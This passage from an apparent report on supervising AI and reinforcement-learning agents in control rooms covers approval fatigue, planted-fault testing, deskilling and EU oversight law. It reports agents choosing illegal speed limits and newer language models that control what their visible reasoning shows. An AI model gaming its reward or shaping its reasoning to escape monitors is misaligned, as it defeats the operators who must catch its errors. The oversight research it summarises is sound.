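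Showing operators the system's confidence has had mixed results. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict incomes with help from a statistical model. Seeing the model's confidence in each case helped people decide when to follow it, but their final accuracy did not improve. That can happen when people have no extra knowledge about the cases where the model is unsure.

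The number a reinforcement-learning agent puts on the screen may not measure confidence. The Nashville policy assigns a probability to each of its five speed limits. If it assigns 95 per cent to 50 mph, it would choose 50 mph on 95 of 100 occasions with the same readings, but this doesn't mean 50 mph is the right limit 95 per cent of the time. A more useful figure would be how often similar choices turned out well in tests.

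A third approach makes people think before they see the advice, or before they can accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some people had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation at once, but they still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

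A dispatcher who spends 90 seconds forming a judgement before seeing each of 40 recommendations uses an hour of the shift. Asking for a first judgement on only the five most serious takes less than eight minutes, and dispatchers are more likely to accept it.

### Approving out of habit

A person who approves a system's actions answers the same question repeatedly, and the answer is almost always yes. Claude Code, Anthropic's language-model agent for writing and running software, used to ask for permission before most actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

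According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if only one request in 100 were dangerous. To measure attention, somebody has to insert a request that people should refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic check, a separate program that blocks risky actions. The published totals allow a fuller comparison:

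| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89 per cent. Together they would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the testers added almost nothing. They were also less likely to catch the commands that the check missed, refusing only 5 per cent of those compared with 15 per cent of the ones it blocked.

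Attention also fell during a session. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product and was defending a decision to stop asking for most approvals. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands each side would have blocked, which is needed for the veto calculation. Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

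People who tire of approving also find ways to avoid it. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned approval requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. A designer who adds an approval step in a control room should expect operators to avoid it too, perhaps by having one colleague click "approve" for the whole shift.

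People supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

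That is plausible, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean people catch more mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17 per cent). People who continue for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Language-model agents can write out their reasoning for a supervisor to read. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide, because newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their visible reasoning shows.

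The most promising remedy is to ask the operator less often, about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some rejections were probably changes of mind, but people had considered the plan. On a railway, a supervisor could approve one plan for handling a blocked line instead of 40 separate platform changes. Fixed rules would then check that each change stayed within the plan.

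### Rejecting sound advice

People can also trust a system too little, especially after watching it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model at work, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. A later study by the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People also liked the adjustable partner in the cooking game, which was a reinforcement-learning agent.

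Operators who distrust a computer aid can perform worse with it than without it. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which an aid made results worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Unfamiliar actions are particularly hard to judge. Reinforcement learning can find good solutions that no operator would have tried, and an operator who rejects every unfamiliar action will lose some of them. But accepting every such action would let through the worst failures. The car that parked on the on-ramp was also doing something unfamiliar, and an operator would have been right to stop it.

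Bainbridge proposed making the computer work by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. The Tennessee authorities made a similar choice when they kept posted limits close to the speed of traffic. Another approach is what-if simulation, in which the operator runs a proposed action through a model of the system before accepting it. This makes the proposal easier to check, as in the maze experiments. Mussi and colleagues report that grid engineers already work this way, exploring remedies by hand and verifying them in a simulator.

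Testing an agent's decision in a simulator is a weaker check if the agent learned in the same simulator. An operator who tested one of the Nashville agents' illegal limits in the agents' own simulator would have seen smooth traffic and no violation. The operator's simulator should therefore come from a different source, or at least include facts that the agent's training left out.

Offering several options may help with both over-reliance and under-reliance, since an operator who dislikes one can choose another without giving up the system's help. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say GridOptions has this advantage but report no experiment that measured it. In the drone experiment, extra options did not make people more accurate. The options need to differ in ways that matter to the operator, and the evidence against each needs to be as easy to find as the evidence for it.

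Leyli-abadi and colleagues also suggest "mirroring", in which software shows operators patterns in their own decisions. A dispatcher who has turned down ten substation changes might learn that nine would have worked.

### False alarms

False alarms cause a different kind of under-reliance, much of it because safe checks far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a grid agent checks for danger every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week, and one of those checks happens during real danger. A sensitive alarm catches 95 per cent of dangers and goes off by mistake in 1 per cent of safe checks. A stricter one catches 80 per cent and goes off by mistake in 0.05 per cent.

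| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a week | About 20 | About 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 44% |
| Dangers caught if operators investigate every alarm | 95% | 80% |
| Dangers caught if they investigate 20% of the sensitive alarms and 90% of the strict ones | 19% | 72% |

The sensitive alarm is better only if people keep responding to it. The last row assumes that they will not, which is truer of some jobs than others. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 real-world alerts from a conventional warning system, 45 per cent of which were false. They found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored the true ones or responded to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

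These controllers could see the aircraft themselves, so they did not depend on the alert. A grid operator whose only sign of trouble is an agent's warning cannot check it that way, so false alarms are likely to do more damage there.

Large faults also set off many alarms at once. Bainbridge warned that many flashing red lights confuse operators. Grouping alarms by cause and ranking the groups by how soon someone must act should help. The ranking can be wrong, so the operator should still be able to open the full list.

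### Losing track of the system

An operator who has to take over needs to know what is going on. Psychologists call this situation awareness, and *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) summarises its three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. A dispatcher might perceive that a line is at 95 per cent of its limit, understand that the cause is an outage on a neighbouring line, and anticipate an overload when demand rises at six o'clock.

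Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects operators' judgement in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that follows rules written by specialists. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well, and the loss was smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions. Showing operators all the data may therefore not be enough to keep their judgement effective.

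Slides hosted by NASA describe a general trade-off in which more automation brings greater benefits while it works and greater problems when it fails. To reduce the problems without losing the benefits, the slides propose transparency, meaning displays that help people understand what the automation is doing.

*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026), for example, presents a display tool for reinforcement-learning agents that defend a simulated computer network. At each step, it shows what the agent perceives beside the network's true state, so a developer can spot an attack that the agent has missed. The tool works only after training has finished, and the paper reports no test with users.

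A live control room has no perfect record of the system's true state to display, but the screen could list information that operators have and the agent lacks, such as roadworks or a repair crew at a substation. In Nashville, this list would have included the lower speed limits near the city centre.

If a new person took the watch every half hour to stay within the limit on attention, they would spend much of that time catching up. Bainbridge also observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A better rota moves people between tasks in the same room, such as watching the agent, planning tomorrow's maintenance and handling calls, so that they keep a general picture. It also has them overlap when they swap.

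Short periods of manual control can also help. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulator while a conventional automatic system controlled the engines. Everybody was poor at noticing the system's failures for the first 40 minutes. Some people then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes before handing it back, and afterwards they noticed significantly more failures. Ten minutes is little to ask, at least where the operator can do the job by hand. Even on Interstate 24, a person could manage a few signs in light traffic.

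### Whether skill fades

Bainbridge expected physical skills to deteriorate without use, leaving formerly experienced operators inexperienced. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The first generation of supervisors learned by running the plant themselves, but their successors will not have had that practice.

The most prominent recent evidence comes from medicine and concerns image recognition, not reinforcement learning. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The clinics used the software on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. Budzyń and colleagues compared how often the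 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in roughly the three months before and after the software arrived.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by about a fifth, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and became less focused and motivated without it.

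Other explanations are hard to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the study had no record of how long they spent looking. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients probably still differed in ways the adjustment missed.

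The last row of the table also counts against a simple loss of skill. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Something that affected every examination, such as busier clinics or different patients, would explain both falls. So would doctors looking less carefully in every examination, with the software making up part of the difference when it was on.

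People with an average of 27 years' experience also probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time, when they discuss whether the passage of time could explain the result. If the software did cause the fall, it seems more likely that the doctors' attention changed than that they lost ability, and attention might recover faster.

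By contrast, a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations at one hospital, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The team included developers of the software. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the software, and found the cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths, but the examinations were matched and not randomised, so the patients may have differed.

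These studies justify monitoring unaided performance, but they do not establish whether or how quickly it declines. Studies of pilots provide better evidence about what to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator without some of their conventional automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures.

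Practice for control-room staff should therefore include diagnosis and planning as well as operating the controls. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical, but gave no measurements of how well either works. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses to specific emergencies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they rarely deal with real faults.

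Inserting known errors, as Anthropic did, is one way to measure whether supervisors are still paying attention. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. Limiting the inserted errors to training sessions, or revealing each one as soon as the operator has responded, reduces that risk.

### A screen for a grid dispatcher

The following example applies these findings to a power grid, using invented figures. In it, a reinforcement-learning agent proposes remedies and can carry out a few of them itself.

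At 14:00, a storm disconnects a line. A neighbouring line now carries 112 per cent of what it can safely carry for long, and automatic protection will disconnect it at 14:20. Mussi and colleagues describe a useful quantity for such cases, the *last time to decide*:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Each remedy has its own:

| Remedy | Time to take effect | Last time to decide | Heaviest line load afterwards | The same, if another line fails | Main drawback |
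|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift output between power stations | 12 minutes | 14:08 | 91% | 99% | Most expensive |
| Reconfigure a substation | 3 minutes | 14:17 | 88% | 117% | Little protection against a second fault |
| Discharge a battery | 1 minute | 14:19 | 96% | 108% | Lasts only 30 minutes |

The safest remedy, the one that copes best with a second fault, expires first. The dispatcher has eight minutes to choose it, but a single countdown to 14:20 would suggest that they had 20.

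The dispatcher sees the information in this order:

1. One alarm appears, naming the overloaded line and the time of the first decision. The storm has set off a dozen other alarms, which the screen groups underneath.
2. A map shows the state of the grid, what the agent is already doing to hold it steady, and anything the agent does not know about, such as repair crews. There is no recommendation yet.
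3. The dispatcher picks the kind of remedy they would try, which takes a few seconds once they have studied the map. The screen skips this step if the first decision is less than five minutes away.
4. The three remedies appear side by side, in the same order every time, with their drawbacks and their record in past tests. The agent's preference is marked but not selected in advance.
5. The dispatcher tests a remedy in a simulator that the agent did not train in, and can change it.
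6. The dispatcher confirms a choice. Ten minutes later, the screen compares the predicted load with the actual one.

The third step is meant to reduce over-reliance, and the last step gives the dispatcher a fair record of the agent's successes and failures. Showing the remedies in a fixed order prevents the dispatcher from simply taking the top one.

If the dispatcher has chosen nothing by 14:07, the agent starts the battery. The battery takes effect at 14:08 and lasts until 14:38, which moves the deadline for ordering the change in power stations from 14:08 to 14:26. Starting the battery at 14:18 would save more of its charge for later, but if it failed to respond, only a minute would remain and it would be too late for the other remedies. If the battery is started at 14:07 and fails to respond, there is still time to reconfigure the substation.

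The dispatcher and the grid company should agree in advance on what the agent may do alone:

| Decision | Can it happen without the dispatcher? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a line before it is damaged | Yes, by the existing automatic protection | A person may be too slow |
| Small battery and capacitor adjustments | Yes, within an agreed range | Frequent and easy to reverse; the screen shows how much of the range is left |
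| Starting the battery at 14:07 | Yes, if nobody has chosen | It buys time, and the dispatcher can stop it |
| Reconfiguring a substation | No | A crew may be working there |
| Shifting output between power stations | No | It is expensive and affects other companies |
| Choosing which district loses power | No | It requires a judgement about competing needs |

The dispatcher does not approve small adjustments individually, so there are few enough approvals for each to get proper attention. The same screen can also provide practice. Grid operators plan remedies for overloads forecast for the next day, which leaves time to correct a poor choice. Once a shift, the screen can hide the agent's options for one of these overloads until the dispatcher has worked out and tested a complete remedy.

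## Testing the human-agent team before it takes control

The design of the dispatcher's screen is based on evidence from other systems, so it is uncertain whether dispatchers using it would catch a bad remedy. Finding out requires testing the dispatcher, the screen and the agent together while mistakes are still harmless.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding test for an agent, based on a simulator course that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers. Expert instructors help to assess the agent. A pass would be good evidence that the agent can control traffic, but not that a controller watching it would notice when it went wrong.

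A person with a working stop button may still fail to use it when they should. The people who tested Claude Code could refuse any command, but they approved most of the dangerous ones.

### Four arms

A useful test has four arms, or conditions, with scenarios of equal difficulty. In this invented example, the team succeeds if it deals with an overload before the line disconnects:

| Arm | Successes in 100 scenarios | What it measures |
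|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | Whether people can still do the job |
| Agent alone | 92 | Whether adding a person helps |
| Both together | 94 | Normal operation |
| Both together, with planted agent faults | 55 | Whether the person catches mistakes |

Without the last arm, the team looks slightly better than either partner alone. With planted faults, the team succeeds in far fewer scenarios than a person working without the agent (55 against 80), so the faulty agent is causing mistakes that people would otherwise avoid. The testers can also run the agent alone with the same faults, which takes none of the operators' time. If the agent succeeded in only 10 scenarios, the person would have rescued about 45 others.

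Testers should scatter planted faults through ordinary sessions, because operators would soon stop believing an agent that was always wrong. They should also vary the order of the arms so that practice does not favour one of them. They need to keep the results with planted faults separate from the rest, since planted faults are much more common than real ones.

The choice of faults matters as much as their number. Some should come from the agent's record of failures, and others from removing information it needs, such as a legal speed limit. Some should develop slowly. The operator must have a fair chance of detecting each fault, because otherwise the test only shows what information is missing from the screen. The sessions also need to include actions by the agent that are sound but unfamiliar, to show whether operators reject everything that looks odd.

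Nobody could set every sign on Interstate 24 by hand, so a test there would replace the first arm with the fixed rules that most such signs follow.

The test should also include other people whose work the agent changes. In a Dutch simulation of automated train operation, described in Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026), the workload of traffic and network controllers rose because the information from the automated trains did not fit the controllers' existing software and procedures.

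### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Harm, delay or cost in the system itself | Using the agent's reward, which may be flawed |
| Faults caught | Share of planted faults that the operator corrects in time | Counting corrections that came too late |
| Correct actions overturned | Share of the agent's correct actions that the operator rejects | Leaving it out, which favours an operator who rejects everything |
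| Time to notice | From the start of the fault to the operator's first response to it | Averaging only the faults that people noticed |
| Time to regain control | From noticing the fault to having the system stable under the operator's control | Stopping the clock when the operator touches the controls |
| Workload | Effort the job demands, from a questionnaire and from performance on a second task | Testing only quiet periods |
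| Recovery | Time until the system is back to normal, and what it loses meanwhile | Ending the scenario at the takeover |

These times can be judged against the latest moment when a decision would still work, which differs between remedies. In the earlier example, the overloaded line would disconnect at 14:20. Suppose the agent proposes a useless remedy at 14:00, and the dispatcher notices at 14:06 and chooses another at 14:11. Reconfiguring a substation takes 3 minutes, so it would work by 14:14. Shifting output between power stations takes 12 minutes, so it would not work until 14:23, after the line had disconnected. The same response time can therefore count as a catch or a miss, depending on which remedies are available.

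Averages can hide the worst cases. If operators notice six of ten faults after two minutes on average and never notice the other four, the average time to notice is still two minutes. A more informative measure is the share of all faults, including missed ones, that operators notice within two minutes, five minutes and so on.

### Why stated trust is not enough

Asking operators whether they trust an agent is much easier than planting faults, but their answers may not show whether they catch its mistakes. Suppose two dispatchers each see 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and each accept 90. One rejects the ten wrong recommendations, while the other rejects ten right ones and accepts every wrong one. Both might give the agent the same trust rating.

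A single rating also averages over situations. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, found that their trust in their tools depends on the local situation and changes with experience. A controller may rely on a tool in light traffic and ignore it in a storm, and both choices could be right.

Trust ratings can still help predict whether people will use a system at all. Physical measurements have a similar limit. AI4REALNET, a European research project, has built software that estimates an operator's stress and mental performance from heart signals. The software might detect that an operator is overloaded, but a calm operator can still approve a bad decision.

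### How many faults to plant

For a rate *p*, the number of independent cases needed for a given margin of error, with 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

If operators catch about 60 per cent of faults, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence requires about 92 planted faults (3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01). Halving the margin requires four times as many.

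A team that fails in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without a failure. So even after 300 clean runs, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent.

| Aim | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a 60% catch rate to within 10 points | About 92 planted faults |
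| Measure it to within 5 points | About 369 planted faults |
| Measure a 3% rate of overturning correct actions to within 1 point | About 1,120 correct actions |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting that a new screen raises the catch rate from 60% to 70% | About 356 planted faults with each screen |
| Rule out a failure rate above 1% | 300 runs with no failures |
| Rule out a failure rate above 0.1% | 3,000 runs with no failures |

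A single test with 92 faults among 1,200 decisions would measure the rates in both the first and third rows. Operators would see a fault about once in every 13 decisions, which is far more often than a good agent fails, so they would probably be more alert than they are at work. The measured catch rate is therefore likely to be higher than the real one. Planting faults less often would be more realistic but would take more of the operators' time.

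### When the same few operators repeat the test

All of these figures assume independent cases, which a control room can rarely supply. Suppose eight operators each face 12 planted faults, for a total of 96. If some operators are consistently better than others, a second fault shown to the same person adds less information than one shown to somebody new. The standard correction divides the number of cases by

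1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of faults per operator and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between operators. With ρ at 0.2, an operator's own catch rate typically lies about 22 points above or below the average of 60 per cent.

| ρ | What the 96 faults are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 independent faults | ±10 points |
| 0.05 | 62 | ±12 points |
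| 0.2 | 30 | ±18 points |
| 0.5 | 15 | ±25 points |

These margins are slightly too narrow for so small a group. Testing each person on more faults would not reduce the uncertainty much. With ρ at 0.2, eight operators can provide the equivalent of at most 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 independent faults, so the margin never falls below about 15 points. Reaching the equivalent of 92 independent faults would take about 25 operators with 12 faults each. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting only one command for each of its 1,053 testers, so no two results came from the same person.

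A small control room may have fewer than 25 operators. If only eight people use the system, a test of all eight can still measure fairly precisely how well they perform, but it doesn't predict how their successors will do.

People also change their behavior during a test. Someone who has caught a planted fault will look harder for the next, so testers should report results for each operator's first planted fault separately from later ones. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for designing experiments in which people encounter an algorithm repeatedly.

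Repeating scenarios also weakens tests of the agent. If an agent always acts the same way in the same situation, 300 runs that replay ten scenarios 30 times each give only as much evidence as ten runs. With no failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is a European project to test such teams across several industries. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and has a budget of about €4 million. Universities are working with the operators of power grids, railways and airspace on six uses of AI that the operators proposed. Part of the work is on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

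Leyli-abadi and colleagues define the project's three degrees of automation. Each one seems to call for different planted faults:

| Degree of automation | What the person and the AI do | A fault worth planting |
|---|---|---|
| Full human control with AI assistance | The AI supplies information and options; the person decides and carries out the action | A bad option with convincing evidence, or a list without the best option |
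| Joint control | Both can observe, decide and act, and each must know what the other is doing | Both act on the same problem, or each leaves it to the other |
| Full AI control | The AI carries out whole tasks, which the person selects and coordinates | The AI fails halfway through a task, and the person has to take over the detailed steps |

The last row reflects the framework's requirement that the system can fall back to a lower degree of automation after a fault, with the person able to control the fine details. A test of full AI control therefore has to include operators working by hand, perhaps after months without doing so.

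The project has also written a test protocol. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes its 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, which cover technical performance, workload, trust and user experience. Special agents disrupt the simulated networks with cyberattacks and equipment failures, and testers measure how well each system recovers.

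This is broader than the four-arm test, but so many indicators can make the results hard to interpret. If testers compared a new tool with the old one on 62 unrelated indicators, using the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three would appear to show a difference even if there were none. It would be sensible to choose in advance a few indicators, such as the share of faults caught, on which a poor result could stop a deployment, and to treat the rest as background.

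So far, few of the findings come from working operators. Judging by the titles, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the only operator test in CORDIS's publication list. The researchers tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four finished without difficulty, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task.

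Three of the eight then used the tool more freely and rated it.

| Measure | Result out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

The study shows that the operators could use the tool. But Viebahn and colleagues chose two of the three raters because they had done especially well on the tasks, and a workload of zero suggests that the tasks were easy. The study didn't include a comparison with operators working without the tool, so it is unclear whether the tool improved their decisions. The tool also never gave poor advice during the test, and Viebahn and colleagues suggest including poor advice in future tests. Because GridOptions uses optimisation, the study provides little evidence about supervising a reinforcement-learning agent.

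For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud in two control-room sessions. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, they have time to compare several forecasts. After a sudden outage, the problem is clear but they need one plan quickly. Koster and colleagues propose a different way of working with the AI for each situation, including one in which the operator narrows the AI's search so that it finishes within five minutes. They did not test whether these designs improve performance. Their interviews suggest that a team test should include both kinds of situation, since an operator who checks advice carefully the day before may not do so with five minutes left.

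Judging by published results, the rest is still a plan. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns, but CORDIS lists the protocol and no results from the campaigns. *AINETUS*, Bessa's presentation of the project's software, scheduled the software's integration at the French grid operator RTE for April 2026 and further releases for September 2026 and March 2027.

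### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises what overseers must be able to do. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to provide competent overseers with training, authority and support.

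Each duty can become a question that a team test answers:

| The overseer must be able to | Testable question |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it | What share of planted faults do operators notice before the last time to decide? |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Do operators make a mistake more often when the agent recommends it than when they work alone? |
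| Interpret its output correctly | Can operators say what the agent will do next, and what information it lacks? |
| Ignore, override or reverse its output | What share of wrong actions do they override, and what share of correct ones? |
| Intervene or stop it safely | How long does it take to reach a safe state, starting from the busiest conditions? |
| Use the training, authority and support that the deployer provides | Do the results hold for the newest operator on a night shift, and can that person order an expensive override without asking permission? |

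The safe state in the fifth row comes from the legal text, quoted in *Article 14 human oversight*, which says a stop button must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Switching off an agent that is holding up the voltage on a weak line may be dangerous, so testers need to press the button while the agent is doing something important.

The duty concerning over-reliance is the hardest to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that supply AI systems and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. Even if a supplier put a warning on the screen and every operator passed a quiz about it, operators could still approve bad decisions. Comparing the mistakes operators make with and without the agent's advice would measure over-reliance directly.

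Article 14 sets no pass mark. The condition for a useful veto gives a minimum, because it can be rearranged to show the lowest catch rate at which a reviewer does more good than harm:

c > [(1 − p)fW + D] ÷ pM

Suppose the agent is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the reviewer overturns 3 per cent of correct actions, and reviewing costs nothing. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the reviewer must catch at least 15 per cent of errors to be better than no reviewer, or 74 per cent if a missed error does only twice as much harm. The remaining errors may still be too harmful to accept, so a company also needs a limit on total harm.

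### When the duties apply

These rules do not yet bind critical infrastructure. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

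The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so companies have no official standard for testing oversight. A grid company that waits for one may have little time left to recruit operators, run a trial and fix any problems it finds.

The date also depends on what the agent does. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. An agent that can disconnect lines fits that description more clearly than a tool that suggests cheaper times for maintenance. Railways and aviation fall mainly under another part of the Act, which takes effect through each sector's own safety law.

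### The aviation approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how people and AI divide the work. Viebahn and colleagues use its categories to describe GridOptions. In the *assistance* mode, AI provides information and helps with choices, but the person makes every decision and carries it out. In the *teaming* mode, the person and the AI cooperate more closely and exchange information in both directions.

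This complements the AI Act, which lists the same oversight abilities for every high-risk system. If GridOptions moved from assistance to teaming, the questions from Article 14 would stay the same, but the test would have to change, because an operator who reliably rejects bad advice might not notice an AI partner changing an agreed plan without telling them. The company should repeat the planted-fault arm for every new mode and after any update that changes which faults the agent is likely to make.

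## Moving from advice to automatic control in the field

After testing its operators and agent together, a company has to decide how much control to give the agent and how quickly. Handing over control in stages lets the company learn from each stage before starting the next, while mistakes still do little harm.

| Stage | What the agent does | What should permit the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Controls a model of the system | It obeys every hard rule in scenarios and layouts it did not train on |
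| Shadow running | Receives live data and logs decisions that nobody carries out | Weeks of sound decisions, including during faults, with an explanation for every odd one |
| Advice | Recommends actions that staff carry out | Staff catch planted errors, and engineers have dealt with the common reasons for rejecting advice |
| Automatic control within guards | Acts inside narrow limits while the old controller stands by | Better results than the old controller under the same conditions, and successful returns to it |
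| Wider authority | Controls more equipment, or works within looser limits | A major update sends the agent back to an earlier stage |
| The way back | Gives up control to the old controller or a person | Somebody has found the cause and agreed to a restart |

Shadow running is safe because the agent's decisions are logged but not carried out, which also means their effects can't be observed. If the agent picks 40 mph while the sign shows 60, the log records how traffic behaved at 60. On a road where few drivers obey the signs, traffic would have been much the same at 40, so shadow running is fairly realistic. But a cooling plant responds directly to its controller, so a log of unused decisions is little help in estimating how much energy they would have saved.

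### The speed-limit signs near Nashville

The system on Interstate 24 has 67 signs, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, each with its own controller. The signs are about half a mile apart on a road that carries some 160,000 vehicles a day. Tennessee switched them on in June 2023 under fixed rules, and the agents took over on 8 March 2024.

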